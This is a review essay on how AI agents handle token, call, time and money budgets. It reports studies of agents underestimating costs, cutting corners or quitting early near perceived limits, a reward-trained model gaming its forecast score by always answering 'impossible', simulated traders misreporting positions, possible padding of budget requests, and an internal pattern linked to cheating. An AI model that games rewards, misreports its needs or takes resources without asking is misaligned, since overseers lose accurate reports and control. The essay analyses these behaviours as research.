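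Liu and colleagues present example runs in which the agent searched broadly with a large budget and narrowly with a small one, as its instructions told it to. They take this as a sign that the agent adapted. The experiments always gave the agent the budget figure and the advice on how to use it together, so they can't show how much each contributed.

Another of their results suggests that seeing the number wasn't the only reason the agent improved. On 114 customer-service tasks, the plain agent performed identically with limits of 30 and 50 calls, and used fewer than 7 on average. With the count and its accompanying advice, success at a limit of 50 rose from 59.0 to 63.2 percent, even though knowing about a limit so far above its needs shouldn't help a good planner. The advice may have encouraged more thorough work, or the difference may be partly chance.

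In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating the budget alone. The agents repaired short faulty programs and were told after each attempt how many hidden tests the program had passed. The main cap was 1,532 tokens, about enough for two attempts. Some agents read a sentence stating the budget. Others read a neutral placebo sentence of similar length, which described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations. The main comparison covered 136 tasks with four runs each, all on an open model with 30 billion parameters.

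| Added sentence | Cap enforced | Runs that repaired the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| Budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% |

Under the enforced cap, stating the budget improved results by 4.4 points over saying nothing, but a neutral placebo sentence improved them by 7.2 points, so the gain can't be attributed to disclosure. The budget sentence did 2.8 points worse than the neutral one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 better. A count after every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place (58.0 against 58.7 percent), and changing the wording didn't help either. In an early trial on a smaller set of tasks, disclosure appeared to have a 7.4-point advantage under a tighter cap. When Nabi and colleagues repeated that comparison on the larger set, disclosure was 4.2 points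 behind.

In 544 runs, the researchers told the agent its cap but didn't enforce it. In 121 of these, the agent continued until it reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget. Without a stated budget, 136 runs reached the ceiling.

These results apply to a small model with little to plan. An agent allowed two attempts at a short program has far fewer ways to divide its budget than one with 50 calls. Nabi and colleagues point out that an agent can count its remaining actions much more easily than its remaining tokens. They tried only one neutral sentence, and its mention of evaluation might have changed the agent's behaviour. Still, the gains on the search questions are small enough that an added sentence of any kind could explain them. The 18.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain that way.

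Training seems to determine whether a model acts on the budget it sees. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, worked with two small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, a set of tasks where agents write Python code to operate simulated apps. The agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn. Before budget training, the larger model completed only 37 percent of tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and it exceeded its token budgets more than half the time. Further training that rewarded only success made the model better at the tasks, but it still used roughly the same amount whatever its budget.

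When the researchers also penalised going over budget, the models generally used more steps and tokens as the stated budget or the difficulty of the task increased. The models also handled step budgets that were not used in training. One simple method gave no reward to any run that went over budget, even a successful one. A harsher method gave such runs a reward of −1, so failing within the budget scored higher than succeeding just beyond it. The harsher method generally produced the best compliance but also reduced success somewhat, probably because the model became hesitant near the limit. Its success rate within budget was, on average across the experiments, 6.0 points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the simple method.

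Cutting off training runs at the limit scored 7.6 points below the best approach. If a run continues past the limit and receives no reward, the model can learn from the steps that took it over the limit. A cut-off removes those steps from training.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a trained model can use the budget number itself. In its system, a controller reads the percentage of the budget remaining and steers a second model's reasoning. In two tests that interfered with this percentage, token use largely stopped following the requested budget.

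### Six problems, one budget

An agent with a single question decides only how much of its budget to use on it. In R³-Bench, Wang and colleagues gave agents six problems with one shared budget, so the agents also had to decide how to divide it. Each of three subjects had 50 sets of problems, and each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, unlabeled and in random order. For agents with tools, only actions that computed something, such as running code or searching a file, counted against the budget. Thinking, reading files and writing down answers did not count.

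The tight budgets ranged from one to eight counted actions across all six problems, and the looser ones from six to 32. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the ideal division perfectly in mathematics under the tight budget, but it had only one counted action and so almost nothing to divide.

The researchers calculated the ideal division from the separate runs described earlier, which covered five budget levels. For each set, they checked all 46,656 ways of giving each problem one of the five levels or nothing, and kept the best that fitted the shared budget. This division helps locate the model's mistakes because it identifies problems that the model had solved alone but then missed in the set.

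In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten counted actions for six programming problems and started on the third. It used five actions writing and rewriting a program, three repairing errors, one producing a version that compiled and one testing it. The program was wrong, and no actions were left for the other five problems. Four of those had each taken the same model only two actions in separate runs. The third problem was one of the easy ones, so the agent hadn't chosen a problem that was obviously too hard. It dealt with each error as it came up and never considered whether the next action would be better used on another problem.

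Ten people read the 18,000 runs and looked for changes of strategy. The shares reported earlier, which were zero for GPT-5.5 and Hy-3, count only runs in which a change followed a new observation and altered something substantial, such as the method or the choice of problem. Only one person labelled each run, so there is no measure of how often readers would have agreed. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking switched off, so the results may understate how well these models can plan.

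The readers also assigned a main cause to each missed problem that would have received part of the budget under the ideal division. Under the tight budget, the most common cause for four models was having spent the budget on other problems, which accounted for 42 percent of these misses for GLM-5.2, 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 66 percent for GPT-5.5 and 95 percent for Hy-3. Under the looser budget, the usual cause was dropping a problem before submitting an answer, which accounted for 38 percent of misses for both GLM-5.2 and Hy-3, 55 percent for GPT-5.5 and 67 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under either budget, Qwen3.7-Max missed problems mostly because it started them too late.

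These agents could see how many actions remained, but they could learn what another action would achieve on a different problem only by trying it. This may be why the rule of looking at every problem first, described earlier, helped most in programming, where a quick test gives useful information. In one matched pair of runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seven actions for six problems. Without added rules, it used six actions on the first two problems and solved two problems in total. When the researchers required it to look at every problem first and limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer, it used two actions on the first problem and one on each of the others, and solved four. On average, however, adding the limit on checks to the looking rule lowered scores in programming and raised them in abstract reasoning.

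An agent can also leave most of its budget unspent because of an error unrelated to planning. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes 60 runs with a budget of 5 million tokens each. Many used up their budget, but in one run the agent opened a data file with millions of entries, saw only the first 49 lines and missed a warning that the display had been cut short. It answered 49, declared the task complete and stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left.

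### Batching and the order of work

Lamb and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of batching. An AppWorld agent can put several calls to an app into one step, so batching lets it make more calls within a limit on steps. After training with three of the penalties for overspending, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. After training on success alone, it made about one call per step at every budget.

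The direction of the effect fits the theory, but the agents didn't come up with batching themselves. The instructions recommended it to every model, including the one that rarely batched. The averages also leave out runs that went over budget, and runs that batch are more likely to stay within it. The experiment does show that a model trained to respect its budget follows this advice more closely when steps are scarce.

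Other experiments give little evidence about whether agents choose to batch. In *W&D* (2026), a research agent saw a countdown and made several tool calls at once, but the surrounding software set the number of calls for each step. In R³-Bench, an agent could do any amount of computation on one problem in a single counted action, but the software blocked commands that touched several problems.

There is similarly little evidence on whether agents do more of their work early. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran more tool calls in parallel early in its context window than near the end. This was the company's impression from building a product, and it also reported hurried and unfinished work. Liu and colleagues' agents searched more broadly at first because they were instructed to. In R³-Bench, models without tools spent heavily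 on whichever problem came first. None of these findings shows an agent choosing to put risky steps earlier or later because of its budget.

### Choosing a different method

A limit can also affect which method an agent uses. In *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents controlled simulated robots. An agent could send commands directly and check the result each time, write a program to control the robot, or train a policy, a separate neural network that learns to control the robot.

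The sharpest contrast comes from a soccer match between humanoid robots. One version of the task gave agents a graphics processor (GPU), a chip used to train neural networks. When the simulation paused while the agent thought, agents with a GPU trained a policy in 10 of 12 attempts and won three. When the match ran continuously, they trained a policy in 7 of 8 and won one. Agents without a GPU wrote the robots' walking movements by hand and won none of their 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained policy and lost 3–13 with a hand-written one.

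Besides the GPU, that version came with a training library, copies of the match to practise on and an example of training in the instructions. The researchers say they can't tell from this one task which of these mattered. The example alone may have suggested the method, just as the advice in Liu and colleagues' instructions may have suggested when to search broadly.

Across a wider sample of 1,489 attempts, the method also varied with time pressure and access. Agents controlled the robot directly in 61 percent of attempts when the simulation waited for them, and wrote programs in 97 percent when it kept running. Writing a program makes sense if the robot has to react faster than the model can think. But the simulation kept running only in tasks with moving objects or opponents, so the type of task may also explain the difference. Agents also wrote programs in 82 percent of attempts when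 they had full information about the simulation and could restart it freely. No attempt reached its token budget, so these results don't show how agents ration tokens.

### Responses to rate-limit errors

All of these experiments limit a total or change the resources available. None measures whether an agent that receives a rate-limit error waits, retries at once or spreads out its later requests. The available evidence on this comes from engineering anecdotes and documentation, including the retry behaviour described earlier, and in most of it the software around the model sets the wait.

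In the robot experiments, agents that couldn't keep up with a running clock usually had a program handle the timing. An agent that reads a rate-limit error could likewise write a script that waits and retries. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents do this, or whether their scripts stay within the limit.

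## Estimating costs, warning early and asking for more

An agent that may run short of budget can carry on, stop, or ask for more. In the earlier example, where the safe path takes 10 calls, an agent with 9 should ask for one more, but to know this it must know the path's length. Ordinary programs don't need to make this kind of estimate. As Foster (2026) notes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the limits on a running program come from outside, and nothing in the system evaluates whether the program should continue.

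An agent can weigh this if it has two estimates, its chance *p* of finishing and the remaining cost *R*. If finishing is worth *V*, carrying on makes sense when

*p* × *V* > λ × *R*,

where λ is again what a unit of budget would earn elsewhere. If *R* is larger than the budget left, the agent has to ask for more, find a cheaper method or stop.

### Forecasting from a replay

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well models make these estimates. An agent first did a task with no budget limit while the researchers logged the outcome and the tokens used in each turn. They then cut the log off after the first turn and showed it to the same model, with a summary of the tokens used so far and a total budget. The model had to estimate a range for how many more tokens the run would need, or answer "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within budget. The researchers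 repeated this for each later turn except the last. Since they knew how the run had ended, they could check every answer. They waited until after the run to ask for forecasts because forecasting also uses tokens, which would have been mixed in with those used for the task.

For runs that succeeded, the score for each forecast is

coverage × tightness.

Coverage is 1 if the true remaining usage lies inside the range and 0 if it doesn't. Tightness is 1 minus the width of the range divided by the true remaining usage, with a minimum of 0. Suppose a run still needs 1,000 tokens. A forecast of 900 to 1,200 scores 1 × (1 − 300/1,000) = 0.7. A forecast of 800 to 950 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000. A forecast of 500 to 1,500 also scores 0 because its width equals the true remaining usage. A forecast of "impossible" scores 0 too. The score penalises high and low misses equally, although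 an agent that asks for too little may fail, while one that asks for too much only ties up budget.

The test covered four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that take several searches. SWE-bench is the family of software-repair tasks described earlier. In Warehouse, the agent runs a simulated electronics business with limits on time, storage and spending. Warehouse has no natural pass mark, so after each run the researchers randomly drew a cash target and three budgets so that half the runs met them.

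The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better at full reasoning effort.

### Low estimates and late warnings

In all four environments, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been used. Their forecasts became sharply pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

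How well a model performed a task was a poor guide to how well it forecast the task's cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, though they describe it in one passage as a correlation with the accuracy of the cost ranges and in another as a correlation with the prediction of success or failure. On Search-R1, for example, Opus answered 75.8 percent of the questions and Sonnet 71.1 percent, but Sonnet's ranges contained the true cost 36.5 percent of the time and Opus's only 23.1 percent. On SWE-bench, Opus repaired the most software, Gemini was best at predicting success or failure, and GPT-5.2 gave the most accurate ranges.

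Seeing more of the run didn't always improve the models' forecasts. When the researchers scored forecasts from every turn instead of only the first, Gemini's score for predicting success or failure rose by 21.9 points on Sokoban, while Qwen's fell by 12.5 points on SWE-bench. In Warehouse, the models usually forecast storage better than a simple rule that multiplies the average amount used per turn so far by the turns remaining, but they often forecast spending no better than the rule did.

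Optimism of this kind would lead an agent to ask for too little, repeatedly. Suppose a job needs 50,000 tokens, the agent has 20,000, and it always forecasts half the tokens it still needs. At the start, it expects to need 25,000 and asks for 5,000 more. If it repeats the forecast after every 10,000 tokens and each request is granted, it will have made five requests for 5,000 tokens each by the time it has used 40,000, and will still be 5,000 short. The approver will have had no chance to consider the full 30,000-token shortfall at once.

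Training helped more with predicting success than with predicting resource use. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban forecasts. Training on worked examples alone raised its accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5 to about 90 percent. The test was evenly split between runs that could and couldn't succeed, so 25.5 percent is worse than guessing, and much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The ranges it predicted for resource use contained the true value 10.5 percent of the time before training and 47 percent after training on examples followed by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. With the same training method, the ranges contained the true value 79 percent of the time for spending in Warehouse and 0 percent of the time on SWE-bench. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept 17 to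 36 percent of their score.

In the replays, a high forecast brought no extra budget and a low one didn't end the run. The study therefore measures forecasting skill, not whether a model would inflate its forecasts to get more budget. But rewards can distort forecasts. When Lin and colleagues skipped the worked examples and used reinforcement learning alone, two versions of the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. That answer reliably earned a small reward on half the cases, while a range earned nothing unless it was correct.

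### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Even late warnings can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28 percent (Opus) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The results behind those totals differ widely between environments. The table gives the range of savings across the five models and their combined number of false alarms, meaning "impossible" answers on runs that succeeded.

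| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms / forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 / 1,677 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 / 2,843 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 / 2,560 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 / 6,399 |

Warehouse accounts for 97 percent of the false alarms and many of the largest savings. GPT-5.2 saved 91 percent there but 19.5 percent on SWE-bench. Warehouse is also where the researchers made runs fail by drawing random targets afterwards, so its results may have little bearing on ordinary work. The forecast totals seem to include forecasts from failed runs, which would make the false-alarm rate on successful runs higher than the table shows.

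The result for software repair is more encouraging, with savings of up to half and no false alarms, though it comes from only 64 runs per model. The savings also exclude the resources used to request a forecast at every turn. An operator could ask less often, or have someone review the run when the forecast is "impossible" instead of ending it.

### Forecasts before the work begins

An operator who has to approve a budget before an agent starts work needs a forecast. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but had to produce an estimate instead of a repair. They compared the estimates with the average of four real attempts by the same model. Several of the researchers also worked on BAGEN, so the two studies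 are not fully independent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of how much text it would write had the highest correlation with actual use, at 0.39. Most models were worse at forecasting how much they would read, which makes up most of the bill because the software resends the whole conversation at every step. All eight models underestimated their use. Forecasting cost GPT-5.2 less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, but it cost Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 more than twice as much as the task.

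Part of the error is unavoidable. Across a model's four attempts at a task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases attempts at the same task differed thirtyfold. No single estimate can be right for all of them, which is a good reason to ask for a range. Human judgment wasn't much better. Experts' ratings of how long a repair would take a person only weakly predicted the number of tokens used.

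Bai and colleagues suggest using the forecasts to identify tasks that are likely to be expensive, so that the provider can warn the user or ask for approval first. They also found that the eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The most expensive attempts also involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. An agent that has used far more tokens than usual may be close to finishing or may be stuck, and the approver should check which before approving more.

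Forecasts of time err in the opposite direction. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three newer models how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit. The forecast was too high for 63 percent of tasks with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 66 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 83 percent with its GPT-5.6 Sol. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. When told how long to work, however, Astra typically came within a factor of 1.2 of that time, so an agent can keep to a limit well even if it can't accurately forecast how much time it needs.

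The studies differed in models and tasks as well as units, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. An operator can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every forecast, because an agent that makes both errors would ask for too many hours and too few tokens. An agent with context anxiety may overstate its token needs too.

The forecast can also come from a source other than the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a cheap probe that predicts the cost of a new coding task. An approver could compare that prediction with the agent's own estimate.

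### When it pays to ask

Suppose an agent can't finish without an extension and is sure to finish with one. If *q* is the chance of approval and *c* the cost of asking, the agent gains from asking when

*q* × *V* > *c*.

If the agent might succeed without extra calls, they are worth only the improvement in its chance of success. The agent with 9 calls can already succeed half the time by trying the shortcut, so a tenth call is worth half of *V*. With a 60 percent chance of approval and *V* = 1, requesting that call is worth 0.3.

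An agent that asks for more budget has to wait, takes up the attention of whoever answers, and may use up some of the budget it has. If the request takes one call, the agent with 9 calls has 8 left and has to ask for two more. If the answer is no, its chance of success is unchanged, because the shortcut works equally often with 8 calls as with 9. But an agent with exactly 10 calls would no longer be certain to succeed if it made an unnecessary request.

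*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a weaker model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands the task over when that has a higher expected value than continuing. The paper proves a limit on how much the model can lose by following this rule, which depends on how accurate its estimates are. An agent with forecasts as optimistic as those in BAGEN would tend to ask for help too late.

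Models also differ in how readily they pass a decision to someone else. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the point at which they do so and found a difference of 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two versions of the same model. When models were told the costs and used extended reasoning, their choices came close to the best possible. The tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions, but the result suggests that agents would make more sensible requests if operators told them what an interruption costs.

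Limiting how many messages an agent can send to a person also changes what it asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents with no limit used 76 percent of their requests to clarify the task and most of the rest to offer suggestions. When agents were allowed one message, 94 percent of their requests were clarifications. They still obtained 1.7 items of information per session, compared with 2.1 without a limit, because they could batch several questions into one message.

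### When approval is routine

If the approver always says yes, the limit no longer constrains the agent, and this can change what the agent does before it asks for anything. The agent with 12 calls should choose the safe path if the limit is firm. If it is sure it can get 3 more calls on request, it effectively has 15 and should try the shortcut first. The shortcut fails half the time, and the agent then asks for the extra 3. The approver sees a small, accurate request, but the agent took the risk only because it expected approval.

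The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He was describing state-owned firms in socialist economies, which expected the state to cover their losses and so had less reason to control costs. An agent whose task budget renews whenever a user types "Continue" is in a similar position if it can predict that reply.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes discouraging agents from repeatedly asking for extra permissions by making each request use more of a budget. The budget refills like a token bucket, and every recent request, even a refused one, increases the amount the next one uses. That increase halves after a set period. If it starts at 100 percent and halves every ten minutes, an agent that asked 10 and 20 minutes ago uses 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 times the normal amount. Helper agents share the history of the agent that started them, so an agent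 can't avoid the increase by having a helper ask. If the budget can't cover an otherwise permissible request, the owner decides. People see fewer requests this way, which may make them less likely to approve by habit.

### Asking for more than is needed

The agent usually knows more than the approver about how the work is going. The same problem arises in companies, where managers who help set their own budgets can overstate their costs to get an easier target. Accounting researchers call the excess "budgetary slack".

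An agent can honestly ask for more calls than it expects to need. Suppose it believes it needs 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 more calls, each equally likely. The average is 6, but a grant of 6 is enough only 60 percent of the time. If the agent is not penalized for unused calls, it does best to ask for 10. It misleads the approver only if it claims to need all 10. An approver who suspects padding may start to cut every request, which gives the agent a reason to pad more.

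Asking for the range separately from the request would make padding easier to see. The operator could compare the ranges with actual use over many runs, as Lin and colleagues did. But this check works poorly if agents spend whatever they receive, like the government agencies with expiring budgets, because the extra spending makes an inflated forecast look accurate.

There is very little evidence on whether AI agents overstate their needs. The closest test is *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026), which simulated a trading firm where two traders reported their positions to a manager who couldn't check them. All the roles used one model, Llama-3.3-70B. In one version, a fixed rule set each trader's budget from what the trader had really done, so a false report gained nothing. In the other, the manager divided the capital based on the reports, so a false report might have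 helped. Traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions in the first version and only 4 of 1,200 in the second. However, they were reporting positions, not needs, and four cases are too few to explain. The researchers also note that they never established that lying would have benefited the traders.

### Do agents ask?

No published experiment seems to have given agents a formal way to request more time, calls or money and recorded how often they asked and whether their reasons were accurate. Some agents have taken more without asking, but this doesn't show what they would say to someone who could refuse a request.

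The closest case is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had 120 hours, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They could check all three budgets at any time. Near the deadline, both submitted drafts that their own reviewing tool had rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers wanted to see the best the agents could manage, so they gave them another 24 hours.

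Experts rejected both papers despite the extra day. One agent spent nine hours of that day testing a new method, which failed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one had stopped 3.5 hours before the original deadline. Their lists of further work may have been sincere, but lack of time wasn't the main obstacle. An approver who checked the unspent budget as well as the lists would have had good reason to doubt that another day would help.

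A third agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the same questions, had the opposite problem. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had spent most of the money trying ideas and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started to write. A forecast on the first day might have led it to explore less or to ask for more money early enough to use it.

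## What agents do as a limit approaches

An agent that expects to run out of tokens may hurry or stop even when it has plenty left. Cognition reported this in 2025 after rebuilding its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). As the model neared the end of its context window, it summarised its work unprompted and made quicker decisions in order to finish. It also wrote more notes to itself, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished although it had ample room to continue.

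According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and states these wrong estimates very precisely. This is odd because Anthropic's API could tell the model the true figure after each tool call. It is unclear from Nolan's account whether the figure failed to reach the model or the model didn't use it. The model stopped rushing its work when Cognition gave it a much larger context window than it was allowed to fill, which suggests that it had rushed because it misjudged the limit.

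Cognition had been testing Sonnet 4.5 extensively for only a few days when it announced the new version of Devin, but Anthropic's engineers noticed the same behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the model wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added resets that let the agent continue with a fresh context. When they ran the same software with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic doesn't explain what changed.

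Newer models can work for much longer. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research describes leaving Claude Fable 5 working on a task at bedtime and finding it still making progress eight hours later. This is a customer story on a vendor's website, and it doesn't mention token limits, so it isn't evidence of how the model behaves when it sees one approaching.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

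Researchers at MIT have tried to measure context anxiety, a term they credit to Cognition's post *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of *n* disks, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 out of the way, and afterwards must move them all back on top. The minimum number of moves is therefore

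*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1.

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two disks takes 3 moves to solve, and one with twelve takes 4,095. The method is the same at every size, but each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each size from 2 to 12 disks, except 9 and 11, and analysed 1,585 answers. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then the full list of moves in a single response. The models had no tools and the prompt stated no budget, so the experiment tests how models act on their own guesses about a limit rather than how agents respond to a known one.

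A language model judge read each piece of reasoning and counted remarks that the final answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out. The researchers attributed a failure to context anxiety if the tested model gave up and cited such a reason, and to a lack of ability if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|
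| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused trouble for Cognition, refused one of the smallest shares of them.

Igbinedion and colleagues compared answers with and without such remarks, adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained the remarks. Correct answers with the remarks used about 2,300 more tokens, or 54 percent more, than those without. They also asked each model how many tokens its answer had taken. Models overestimated by about 24 percent when they had made such remarks and underestimated by 19 percent when they hadn't. The researchers conclude that models give up because they overestimate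 what the task will take.

To see whether training could change this, they fine-tuned a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning that led to correct answers and contained no such remarks. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. For comparison, they trained a second copy on all the correct reasoning, with or without the remarks. They also tested both copies on a new task, which was to find the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells.

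| Test | Before training: accuracy | Filtered training: accuracy | Unfiltered training: accuracy | Detected anxiety, before → after filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 5% → 2% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% | 28% → 12% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 63% → 34% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | – |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | – |

Filtered training cut the remarks roughly in half, so training can change the behaviour. It improved puzzle accuracy much less. The percentages are consistent with 30 problems per test, so the gain at 7 disks would be one extra puzzle solved, even though the remarks fell by 29 points. The trained model mostly continued longer before failing, sometimes for up to 38,000 tokens. It improved much more on the small grid, but so did the copy trained on unfiltered reasoning.

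### Other reasons to refuse

A model may decline to print thousands of moves because it concludes that nobody wants to read them, or because its training favoured short answers. The judge is instructed to count remarks that a full answer would be "impractical" as well as remarks about running out of tokens, so its results can't distinguish these reasons from a mistaken belief about the limit.

Some of the refusals were also correct. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, so the solution would need about 102,000 tokens, but the researchers capped both Claude models at 64,000. Other models use about 13 tokens per move, or 53,000 for the puzzle. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had caps of 60,000, which leaves less than 7,000 for reasoning if the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer. The paper nevertheless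 describes every puzzle as well within the models' limits. It also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 percent of the 12-disk puzzles, which would be impossible if its token figures were right. A 10-disk solution would fit within the caps, because even a Claude model would need only about 26,000 tokens.

The estimates are weak evidence about what caused a model to give up, because the researchers collected them after the model had finished its answer. The prompt showed the model its own solution and asked it to count the solution's tokens, excluding the reasoning. This tests how well a model judges the length of a text it can see, rather than what it expected before it started. A model that had written out the first few moves and described the rest might also have given a figure for the complete list, which would look like a large overestimate.

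The 54 percent increase in length could also be partly a cause of the remarks about length rather than a result of them, since longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make such remarks and the judge more text in which to find one. On the grid task, correct answers that contained such remarks were shorter than the others, so if concern about space does make a model's reasoning longer, it doesn't do so consistently.

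The judge was fairly unreliable. Three people labelled a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning. A panel of six judge models flagged 21.2 percent of those that the people considered free of context anxiety and missed 20 percent of those that the people flagged. The people agreed only moderately with each other. The shares for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are below the false alarm rate, so they may contain little or no real context anxiety. The shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are too high to be explained by false alarms alone.

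The grid task is in one respect the better test, because a model that calls the answer too long is clearly wrong. The prompt asks for one direction per line, so even the largest grid needs only about 24 short lines. Accuracy was again lower when the judge detected such remarks, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, this doesn't show whether the remarks or the errors came first, since a model that has already lost track of its position in the grid may be more likely to say the answer is too long and stop.

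### Hurrying despite a low estimate

These overestimates seem to conflict with Lin and colleagues' replays and Bai and colleagues' forecasts for software repairs, in which agents usually underestimated their token use. Selection explains part of the difference, because Igbinedion and colleagues found overestimates only in answers where the model had complained about length, and underestimates in the rest. The tasks also differ, since an agent repairing software has to forecast errors, retries and tool results it hasn't seen, and can easily leave some out, while the model solving Tower of Hanoi only had to count the length of a predictable answer.

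An agent can also hurry without overestimating what the task needs. It will do so whenever

estimated need > estimated supply,

and both estimates can be too low. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens left and needs 60,000. It expects to need 45,000, which is too optimistic, but it believes that only 40,000 remain. It will hurry or stop, although it could have finished comfortably. This may be what happened with Sonnet 4.5, which underestimated its token use in Bai and colleagues' study and, according to Cognition, underestimated how many tokens it had left.

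A reliable countdown corrects only the agent's estimate of how many tokens it has left, not its estimate of how many the job needs. In this example, an agent that learned it had 100,000 tokens would carry on. If it had only 50,000, the correct count would make it more likely to continue with a job it couldn't finish, because it would still expect to need only 45,000.

### The "desperate" pattern

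Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) links token use in Sonnet 4.5 to an internal pattern that can also lead the model to cheat. To find patterns that correspond to emotions, the researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. From these they derived a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

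To check that the patterns responded to meaning, the researchers changed only one number in a prompt, the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking. At larger, more dangerous doses, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

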